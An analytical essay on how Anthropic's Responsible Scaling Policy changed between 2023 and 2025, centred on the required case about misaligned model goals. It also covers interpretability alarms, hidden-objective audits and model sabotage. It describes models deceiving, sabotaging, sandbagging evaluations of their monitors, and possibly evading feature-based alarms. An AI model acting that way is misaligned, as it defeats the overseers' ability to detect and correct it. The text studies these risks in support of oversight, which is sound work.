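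Anthropic justified the new threshold mainly by arguing that automated research could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate the risks. It didn't explain why the ability to automate AI research in particular should call for a case about misaligned goals. One plausible reason is that a model doing AI research would help to build and test its successors, so any hidden aims it had could do unusual damage. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) does not mention misaligned goals in describing the threshold, and refers only to "additional safety assurances".

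### Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint

In version 1.0, early signs that a model could replicate autonomously were enough to put it at ASL-3, and a stronger form of this ability was one of Anthropic's guesses at the criteria for ASL-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned the weaker form into the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

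Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities did not need ASL-3 protection at the levels it had first considered.

The checkpoint is still useful because failing it is enough to rule out the harder AI R&D threshold. A model that cannot do a wide range of tasks lasting a few hours can hardly replace a researcher. Anthropic also aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model passed the checkpoint. But the stronger form of replication no longer had its own threshold, so a model that could copy itself and evade shutdown would not need an affirmative case about its goals unless it also crossed the AI R&D threshold.

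Stein-Perlman also noticed that the 2023 policy had used the term "containment", which covered both models escaping and people stealing them, while the new one used only "security". He wrote in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that, apart from a passing reference to autonomous replication, the policy had nothing on models copying themselves out, scheming or control. This slightly overstates the omission, because the expected affirmative case about misaligned goals deals with much the same worry as scheming, but he is right about the safeguards Anthropic had actually specified.

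Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds. It said it would add them to the policy, perhaps without covering every risk. Before deploying any model that had crossed an ASL-3 threshold, it would test the model against the ASL-4 thresholds. It expected a model past the AI R&D threshold to need security against theft by state-level actors, especially if progress was accelerating dramatically. The announcement called this level of security "potentially ASL-4 or higher". Anthropic did not promise to describe any other ASL-4 safeguards.

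### Why Anthropic wanted looser rules

Anthropic mainly argued that a year of experience had shown some rules to be too rigid. In its announcement, it reported a few lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, replaced some placeholder tests without being clear about how and where to record the change, and run some tests without using standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

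The changelog gives further reasons. Testing every three months had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

A dispute in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows how a precise number can mislead. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing the 2023 replication threshold, which was success on half the tasks. He withdrew the accusation after another commenter argued that the threshold referred to a broad range of possible tasks and that the five in the policy were only examples. The commenter added that five tasks made a poor warning test, since a model that could do half the full range might easily pass only two of them. With a 50% chance of passing each task independently, a model would pass two or fewer half the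 time.

These are good reasons for changing how Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities, but they don't apply to the interpretability item, which had no schedule, fixed test or pass mark and had played no part in the lapses. The argument from May 2024, that nobody could say in advance which safeguards would work, applies better. But Anthropic had already labelled the ASL-4 sketch a guess, so keeping it would not have committed the company to following it. Deleting it removed the policy's only statement about what kind of evidence a case about a model's goals might need.

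### Reactions

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the update. Anthropic had scored highest of the six companies in the first ratings, according to TIME's report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

SaferAI's main objection, as a commenter quoted it in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. Anthropic would now show that a model was below a threshold when the need arose, which made it easier to change the standards as models improved. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the company learned more, and thought Anthropic was in effect asking to be trusted.

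Stein-Perlman agreed that the policy was vaguer and that the AI research threshold was "much higher" than the replication threshold it replaced. He did not think the weapons threshold or the security standard had become clearly weaker, and he doubted that the old policy was ever as precise as SaferAI suggested. SaferAI's own example partly supports that doubt, because the old 50 per cent pass mark and the new 1,000-fold increase it contrasts are both numerical. More importantly, the old policy gave sample tasks for testing models against its pass mark, while the new one leaves the measurement to Anthropic.

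The score covers risk management as a whole, so it is weak evidence about interpretability. It is also hard to compare with later ratings, because by July 2025 SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives Anthropic's result as 35 per cent, the highest of any company, but that is not evidence of a further decline from 1.9 out of 5.

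Other critics asked whether a less specific policy could still constrain a company that did not take the risks seriously. Some called this the "LeCun test", after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who dismisses fears of catastrophe. Stein-Perlman thought version 2.0 failed it because so much depended on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He accepted that the right safeguards were hard to specify in advance, and had expected the change after reading *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. But he thought a looser standard needed strong outside auditing to compensate.

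One critic of the new security standard changed position during the discussion, conceding that a company could waste effort by committing early to measures that turned out not to be the best. Another commenter thought the new standard was clearer on the most important points because it specified which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would check its defences.

An Anthropic employee replied in the same discussion that no outside organisation could yet carry out the audits Stein-Perlman wanted, and that Anthropic was funding new evaluators. Someone from METR, the obvious candidate to do the audits, agreed that METR had limited capacity but thought it misleading to blame a shortage of auditors. They said the bigger obstacle was companies' unwillingness to provide access and information, and that METR could review a proposed policy or place an observer inside a company with much less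 work than a full evaluation. This was a strong reply, because a modest outside check on Anthropic's reasoning was possible in 2024 even if a full audit was not.

### The six questions

The table compares the two versions on the case about a model's own goals.

| Question | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How binding is it? | Part of a guess about ASL-4 | An expected requirement |
| What triggers it? | Any of three guessed criteria for ASL-4 | The AI R&D threshold |
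| What must Anthropic show? | Models "will not" try to undermine safety measures or cause catastrophe | Something "strong" about the risk of misaligned goals |
| What evidence does the text name? | Interpretability, alignment training and evaluations | None |
| When is it due? | No clear deadline for describing or making the case | More detail at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint; no clear deadline for making it |
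| Who judges it? | Nobody named, with external audits to support verification | Nobody named |

A new footnote made all the Required Safeguards less binding. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In 2023 the only stated exception had been for an extreme emergency, but now an ordinary competitor could trigger one. The new exception could also cover the affirmative case once Anthropic had made it a requirement. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman accepted the basic idea but wanted Anthropic to commit to a much blunter warning, such as how many deaths a year it expected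 its own work to cause.

The timing of the case also remained uncertain. Anthropic considered ASL-3 security enough to continue training a model, even without the ASL-3 deployment measures. If it took the same approach past the AI R&D threshold, it could keep training a model before making any argument about the model's goals.

For Capability and Safeguards Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were to make the decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic did not say whether the case about misaligned goals would go through the same process. It asked for "accountability" without saying to whom. It also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a case without assessing its quality.

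## 2023 to 2025: what an interpretability argument for ASL-4 would have to show

In 2023 Anthropic suggested that it might use interpretability to demonstrate safety "mechanistically", but it never explained in the policy what such a demonstration would contain. Its closest public explanation was *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a post by Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse. Anthropic published it on its Alignment Science Blog in November 2024, a month after removing interpretability from the policy.

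Grosse offered the sketches as hypothetical examples for discussion, not as company policy or a forecast of what Anthropic would do. All three deal with sabotage, the risk that a capable model deliberately undermines its own testing or monitoring. One relies on interpretability, another on the claim that Anthropic could limit the harm a malign model did, and the third on the claim that training had not rewarded deception.

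### The interpretability sketch

Grosse wrote the sketch as if Anthropic had already run the experiments and they had gone well. On that assumption, he concludes that the model could not sabotage the company or weaken its oversight without setting off an alarm based on its internal features, and that people would then examine the session in detail.

In 2023 Anthropic asked for an argument that models "will not" attempt such things. Grosse argues only that an attempt would be noticed. This is mostly what Greenblatt called control, except that the alarm responds to activity inside the model instead of to its outputs. If the alarm were reliable, a long period without one would also be evidence about what the model was trying to do.

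Anthropic would build the alarm by using sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features connected with deception and harmful planning, then measuring how strongly they fired whenever the model was in use. Features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never fire. If they fired more than a handful of times, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some settings. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, contrasts a model that lies while playing a shady car salesman, which is harmless, with one that lies about a backdoor in code.

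The argument depends most heavily on the premise that a model cannot commit sabotage without using these features. Grosse's evidence would come from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. In the imagined results, switching off the worrying features stopped the harmful behaviour in every model organism. That would be good evidence that those models used the features, but much weaker evidence that a different model, with a goal nobody had planted, would use them too.

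The sketch involves only three hypothetical model organisms. Even if they were a random sample of all misaligned models, an alarm that caught all three could still miss 63 per cent of cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would not be a random sample, because researchers can only build the kinds of misalignment they have thought of.

Anthropic would also have to show that the model was not behaving differently because it recognised a test. Grosse suggests adjusting features related to truth until the model is confident that it is in a test, or that nobody is watching, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. But this requires a feature for what the model itself takes to be true. A language model also has to keep track of what characters, users and authors believe, and its own beliefs may be hard to tell apart from theirs.

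The argument also assumes that the model cannot manipulate its internal activity to avoid setting off the alarm. Anthropic would never train the model using the monitored features, because that training could teach the model to avoid setting off the alarm while still misbehaving. Grosse thought it implausible that a model could learn to do this without such training, but he added that a real safety case would have to justify that claim and that he did not have a clear picture of how.

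To test the whole system, one team would try to build a misaligned model that escaped detection and another would try to catch it. People examining a session would still need to recognise sabotage and stop it before it did damage.

Goldowsky-Dill asked how Anthropic would find features of high concern. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and features of high concern, by definition, almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could look for them in a version of the model that had not yet had safety training, in transcripts of bad behaviour from elsewhere, or in the model itself after pushing it to misbehave. In each case they would have to hope that the same features fired when the model misbehaved on its own. He thought they could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

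A reply defending the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and might have no solution. If single features turned out to be too ambiguous, a rule could combine several. For example, the alarm might go off when the model represented an intent to do harm and did not attribute that intent to a fictional character.

The post also acknowledges that model organisms may not resemble models that become misaligned on their own, and that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Almost a year later, Anthropic wrote that it had published such sketches but had never prepared a complete affirmative case.

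### What researchers could find inside a model

When Anthropic wrote version 1.0, its researchers were about to publish *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), which applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model. They found features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, among others, and features that predicted common nouns in a particular context, such as biological terms after "the". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) says that a major concern at the time was that the method might not work on large models. The 2023 result therefore established little more for a safety case than that the method was worth pursuing.

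Templeton and colleagues addressed that concern in May 2024. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was already selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word). The features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

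Scaling Monosemanticity tested some of Claude 3 Sonnet's features carefully. For four of them, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations each against the proposed description, and the strongest activations all matched it well. The paper also reports experiments that changed how strongly features were active. One feature fired on many kinds of programming error. When it was turned up on correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When it was turned down on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

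Some of the features they found related to lying, power-seeking and "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these features, because knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. They wrote that their work had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. A developer could have cited the paper to show that a commercial model contained a particular feature and that this feature affected its behaviour, which would have been enough to propose an alarm like Grosse's but not to rely on one.

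Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) came closer to testing what a safety case would need. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the first group had done.

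Three of the four teams found the objective (*AuditBench*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. The teams could also use behavioural tests and interpretability tools. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively, but the result does not show how they would have done with interpretability alone.

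This study could support a claim about an auditing process, namely that skilled people with good access can find a concealed objective in at least one model. Anthropic has its own training data, so the fourth team's failure matters less for its internal audits than for outside reviewers who can only use the finished model. But the three successes may overstate how well internal audits would work. The first group designed the training to produce the hidden objective, and a goal that arose by accident might leave much less evidence in the data.

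### What later work changed

Later researchers tested auditing methods on more models and automated some of the work. By July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents that could uncover hidden goals in test models. In 2026 it released *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours planted in them. The models differ in their behaviours and in how firmly they have learned to conceal them, because a model that reveals its behaviour when asked is a poor substitute for one that conceals it.

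*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the result mainly suggests that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging Anthropic openly.

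Other work has narrowed the search inside a model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how researchers at OpenAI compared a model before and after harmful training and picked out the features whose activity had changed most, which left far fewer features to examine. This comparison helps explain how a known problem arose, but anyone using it to look for an unknown problem would need an earlier version of the model that they already had reason to trust.

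Researchers have also had some success without sparse autoencoders. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could detect when a model with a planted backdoor was about to behave dangerously. In December 2025, it described language models trained to answer questions in plain English about a model's internal activity, and tested whether they could uncover misalignment that further training had introduced.

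All this makes it more credible that an audit would find a serious problem. But in most cases the researchers knew there was a problem to find, because they or their colleagues had put it there.

### Why it is harder to show that a dangerous goal is absent

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has a feature linked to deception. They give it passages about deceit, see which features activate and choose a promising one. They check that the feature activates strongly only when deception is involved, then amplify it and see whether the model becomes more deceptive. If it does, they have found such a feature, even if their sparse autoencoder has missed 99 per cent of the model's other concepts.

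Finding a representation of deception in a model doesn't show whether the model has a dangerous goal, since any model that can follow the plot of a crime novel probably represents deception.

Now suppose they want to show that the model has no dangerous goal. They go through every feature they have and find nothing alarming. Before they can conclude that there is no such goal, they need reason to believe all of the following:

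1. If the model had a dangerous goal, their set of features would include it.
2. The goal would not be spread across several features that look harmless on their own.
3. They would recognise the relevant feature when they saw it.
4. The feature would fire on the material they examined, in the part of the model they examined.

Results from Claude 3 Sonnet show how demanding this is. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even with their largest sparse autoencoder. They knew what was missing because they could compare the features with a list of boroughs, but nobody has a list of all the goals a model might have.

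Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, finding a feature specific to it would take roughly a billion working features. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features, but about 65 per cent never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features, and they would have needed some eighty times as many. This is a particular problem for safety, which *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a "low-frequency concept domain". The paper also describes explaining features in detail as prohibitively expensive.

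A model can also represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A model might similarly represent a plan to deceive its developers by combining ordinary features for planning, secrecy and the company's name, none of which would cause concern on its own.

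Researchers also cannot safely focus on the features that fire most strongly. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for California was among the five that most affected the answer, but it ranked only 97th in activation strength.

A feature is specific if the concept is present whenever the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Researchers mainly need specificity to show that a deception feature exists, but they need sensitivity to treat its inactivity as evidence that deception is absent. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure and largely left it to future work.

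Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If a dangerous goal were as likely to have a feature as a London borough, and researchers always recognised it, the search would catch 60 per cent of dangerous models. The chance of danger after a clean result would be:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent

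If researchers recognised the feature only 80 per cent of the time, and it fired on their material only 80 per cent of the time, the search would catch about 38 per cent of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). After a clean result, the chance that the model was dangerous would still be about 6 per cent. To bring that down to 0.1 per cent, the search would have to catch about 99 per cent of dangerous models.

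So the search can be useful even if it misses a great deal, but it can come close to proving safety only if it misses almost nothing. Grosse's sketch avoids part of this difficulty because the alarm only needs to catch a model that acts on a dangerous goal, not one that merely has one. But the alarm must still be sensitive, because a model could do serious harm using features that Anthropic was not monitoring.

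### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. It described the long-term aim as a kind of brain scan for AI that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought that carrying out and formalising such tests would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and released ASL-4 models. The policy in force at the time did not mention interpretability.

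He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on it becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. These dates are compatible if the 2027 goal is more modest, as the word "most" suggests. Detecting 90 per cent of dangerous goals would count as "most", but in the example above, a clean result would still leave about a 1 per cent chance of danger.

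Amodei feared that this would be too late. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they worked. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3 per cent at best.

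He proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety policies and how they carry them out, "including how they're using interpretability to test models before release". Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He did not want governments to require interpretability tests yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for. A company could comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that it made little use of interpretability, so the rule would have made that omission public but would not have restored even the tentative expectation of 2023.

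Amodei's position had also softened since his speech at Bletchley, where he spoke of precise understanding. In 2025 he wrote that interpretability was "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that each advance made it easier to diagnose problems. He thought it was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI was dangerous, if such evidence existed. Interpretability is strongest at this kind of task, finding something that is present.

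### Does interpretability have to be reliable on its own?

A search that catches 99 per cent of dangerous models would be valuable, but a developer would also have to know that it was that reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a search misses no more than 1 per cent of misaligned models, researchers would need to test it on about 300 of them and catch every one. Catching all 56 models in AuditBench would show, with the same confidence, only that the search misses no more than about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the test models are a representative sample of the models people are worried about, which nobody can currently establish.

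The most serious objection to resting a safety case on interpretability is that a method that usually works is not enough when a failure could be catastrophic, and the evidence needed grows very quickly as the required reliability rises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that going from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes far more rigour and evidence. They also argue that anyone relying on a simplified model of a system should show that it is true enough for the decision at hand. A sparse autoencoder's account of a language model is such a simplified model. It may be true enough to help a researcher find a bug but much too rough to justify releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

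The objection applies to other methods too. *Safety Cases* rates sixteen possible arguments by how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. If every argument had to be sufficient on its own, developers could not make a safety case for a dangerous model.

Supporters of interpretability can therefore reply that it only has to add something to the other evidence. Amodei writes in a footnote that he does not mean to imply that interpretability is the only way to reduce risk. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and a search of the model's internals misses 40 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 4 per cent of dangerous models will get past both, so adding the search more than halves the failures even though it is much less reliable than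 the tests.

But if the models that fool the behavioural tests are also the ones whose internal goals are hardest to find, the combined figure could be as high as 10 per cent, in which case the search would have added nothing. The case for interpretability is that it should fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do, because a model can behave well in a test without hiding what is going on inside it.

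To keep the two kinds of evidence independent, developers have to limit how they use interpretability in training. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set, the examples researchers hold back from training to check what a model has learned. He recommends that developers be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability results, since the model might then learn to look safe internally as well. He also warns against consulting the results too often while adjusting training, which would have the same effect more slowly.

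This seems a good reply to the claim that interpretability is useless unless it is highly reliable. It gives interpretability a smaller role than Amodei did at Bletchley, but that role fits the wording of version 1.0. But combining several kinds of evidence does not guarantee a good case. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the traditional approach, based on capability, alignment and control, is inadequate for today's models.

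The reply leaves Anthropic to decide how much each kind of evidence should count and what to do when they conflict. Anthropic could not have borrowed an accepted standard. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that there was no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind such a safety case.

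## Spring 2025: versions 2.1 and 2.2 and the release of Claude Opus 4

In October 2024 Anthropic only expected to need a case about misaligned goals. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, it committed to making one and described what it would contain. It made a narrower change in version 2.2 on 14 May. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protection, and critics asked what had happened to the promise to define ASL-4.

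### Two thresholds become four

Under version 2.0, a model crossed the AI R&D threshold if it could either replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic split these criteria into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, but still defined dramatic acceleration as roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year.

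Anthropic also renamed its weapons threshold CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and added CBRN-4 above it. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already has expert teams, for example by designing new weapons. Under Anthropic's working definition, which concerns biology, the model would have to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly match a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

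| Threshold | Ability | Security | Deployment | Case about misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | None |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 | Nothing beyond ASL-2 | Anthropic "will develop" one |
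| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 | Nothing beyond ASL-2 | Expected |

The numbering is confusing, because AI R&D-4 does not require ASL-4 safeguards. It requires only ASL-3 security, and ASL-4 security starts at AI R&D-5.

Splitting the threshold loosened one security requirement and tightened another. In version 2.0, Anthropic had required ASL-3 security for both abilities and expected to need protection against theft by states as well, especially if progress was accelerating dramatically. Five months later, in version 2.1, it dropped that expectation for AI R&D-4, the ability to replace junior researchers. It made protection against theft by states a firm minimum for AI R&D-5, the ability to transform the pace of progress.

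The table also shows that the affirmative case had narrowed. In 2023, Anthropic's sketch would have applied it to any model that met one of three criteria: critical misuse, autonomous replication or autonomous AI research. By March 2025, only AI research triggered it. A model that could help a state design a new biological weapon would need no argument about its own goals unless it could also automate AI research. Such a model would be dangerous if it had aims of its own, though one defence of the narrower rule is that the danger at CBRN-4 comes mainly from the people using the model. There is also no guarantee that models will gain the research ability first. At the lower level, weapons knowledge was the first reason Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

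### What the case must contain

For a model past AI R&D-4, Anthropic wrote that "we will develop an affirmative case" with two parts. It must identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals", and it must explain how it has mitigated them "to acceptable levels". It will describe, "as relevant":

- evidence on the model's capabilities
- evidence on AI alignment
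- mitigations, such as monitoring and other safeguards
- its overall reasoning.

This is much more definite than the version 2.0 wording, which only required the case to be "about the risk". The case now has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. The mitigations must also already be working, because Anthropic has to explain how it *has* mitigated the risks.

Anthropic also dropped the requirement that the case be "strong", which probably matters little now that the case has a stated conclusion. It also removed the requirement that the case be "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". That phrase was vague, but it was the only indication that somebody would be responsible for the case.

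The remaining wording leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The policy uses the phrase "acceptable levels" throughout without defining it or giving a figure. "As relevant" allows Anthropic to leave out a type of evidence it considers irrelevant, and it only has to cover the "most immediate and relevant" risks. Elsewhere, version 2.1 is stricter. When Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities, it must make a compelling case that it has not overlooked any route to harm that carries substantial risk. It has no similar duty to check for overlooked risks when it argues about misaligned goals, although those risks are probably harder to list.

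The word "interpretability" does not appear in version 2.1 or 2.2, including the appendices and changelogs. Anthropic could still use interpretability to satisfy the clause, since a study of a model's internal features would count as evidence on alignment and an alarm like the one in Grosse's sketch would count as monitoring. But a case based entirely on behavioural tests and output monitoring would satisfy it just as well.

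### From what a model will try to how much risk remains

In 2023 the case had to show that models "will not" try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. That is a claim about what a model is inclined to do. In 2025 it had to show that the risk was acceptable, which also depends on whether an attempt would succeed. In simplified form:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

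Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic estimates a model has a 10 per cent chance of attempting serious sabotage. If its safeguards would stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. The risk is the same for a model with a 1 per cent chance of attempting sabotage and safeguards that stop only 90 per cent of attempts. The two cases are equally good under the 2025 wording, but the first would clearly fail under the 2023 wording, because nobody could say that a model with a 10 per cent chance of attempting sabotage "will not" do it.

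Anthropic can therefore argue from weak capabilities or strong safeguards instead of knowledge of the model's goals, which makes the case much easier to write. Nobody could show in 2025 that searching a model's internals was reliable enough to rule out dangerous goals, but Anthropic could test its monitoring by asking people or other models to evade it.

A good argument for the change is that the policy exists to prevent harm, and a developer that cannot yet read a model's goals can still limit what the model is able to do. Greenblatt had argued in 2023 that such control arguments were the more realistic ones. A standard that no developer could meet might also have led Anthropic to rewrite the policy instead of pausing.

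Anthropic only has to make the case once a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does. By then, an argument that the model is too weak to cause trouble will be less convincing. It may not fail completely, since a model could be good at research and still be bad at hiding sabotage for months. But Anthropic would probably have to rely more on its safeguards, and the model might help to build or test them.

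Evidence about what a model is trying to do matters even in a case built mainly on safeguards, because estimates of how well the safeguards work depend partly on the model's behaviour. If Anthropic asks a model to try to evade monitoring and the model holds back, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. In the example above, if the safeguards would really stop only 80 per cent of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe would be 2 per cent, twenty times the estimate.

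### Version 2.2 and sabotage from inside the company

The only change to the requirements in version 2.2 was to a footnote about employees who might steal a model. In version 2.1, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 Security Standard. In version 2.2, it excluded anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access, whether or not a state was involved. It called these people "sophisticated" insiders, although it defined them by their access rather than their skill.

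Anthropic explained the change in the changelog by saying that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not affect the risk much. This is a judgement about likelihood, because a single employee who stole and published the weights would also give everyone an unguarded model.

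The explanation for AI R&D-4 matters more for the affirmative case. Anthropic wrote that the threats at this threshold generally involve AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than depending on anyone stealing the weights. In version 2.0, it had justified the threshold mainly by the danger that AI progress would outpace its evaluations. The new explanation gave a clear reason to require a case about the goals of a model that can do research.

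This reason also suggests that the affirmative case must provide most of the protection at AI R&D-4, where Anthropic requires only that case and ASL-3 security. If the main threat is sabotage by the model, protection against thieves does little to reduce it. Some security measures, such as access controls, might also hinder a rogue model, but Anthropic designed the standard to stop groups of people, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not say whether an AI agent working inside the company would count as an insider. If so, an agent with access to the systems that process weights would belong to the group that Anthropic had just excluded.

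Sabotage by a capable model is also the threat that good behaviour in tests does least to rule out. Anthropic's explanation of AI R&D-4 therefore strengthens the case for interpretability evidence, although Anthropic did not ask for any.

### The end of the promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level's tests before training models at the level below, so that it would always have guardrails for its next model. By October 2024 it was promising only to add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and test against them before deploying a model past an ASL-3 threshold.

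Version 2.1 added those thresholds but ended the general rule. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because it would add unnecessary complexity, since thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, each time Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds and add any for which the new safeguards would be insufficient.

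Anthropic's thresholds partly support this. AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 have the same number but require different levels of security, so it is unclear which marks the "next level". But Anthropic could have made the promise separately for each type of ability, for example by promising to publish tests for CBRN-4 before training any model past CBRN-3. The lack of neat levels was a reason to reword the promise, but it does not explain why Anthropic stopped committing to define tests in advance.

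Anthropic had still written almost none of the ASL-4 safeguards. It said that the security standard would protect against theft by states, and that it planned to explain what ASL-4 involved "in a future update". It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. This deadline is roughly one level later than the 2023 deadline. It is also harder to apply to training, because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so Anthropic would have to rely on forecasts to know when the deadline was close.

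The 2023 sketch of ASL-4 safeguards listed five items. By spring 2025, Anthropic had worked out only one of them in any detail, the affirmative case, and had attached it to a threshold that did not require ASL-4.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action", prompted by continued improvements in the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The decision applied the rule, kept from version 2.0, that a model counts as past a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise.

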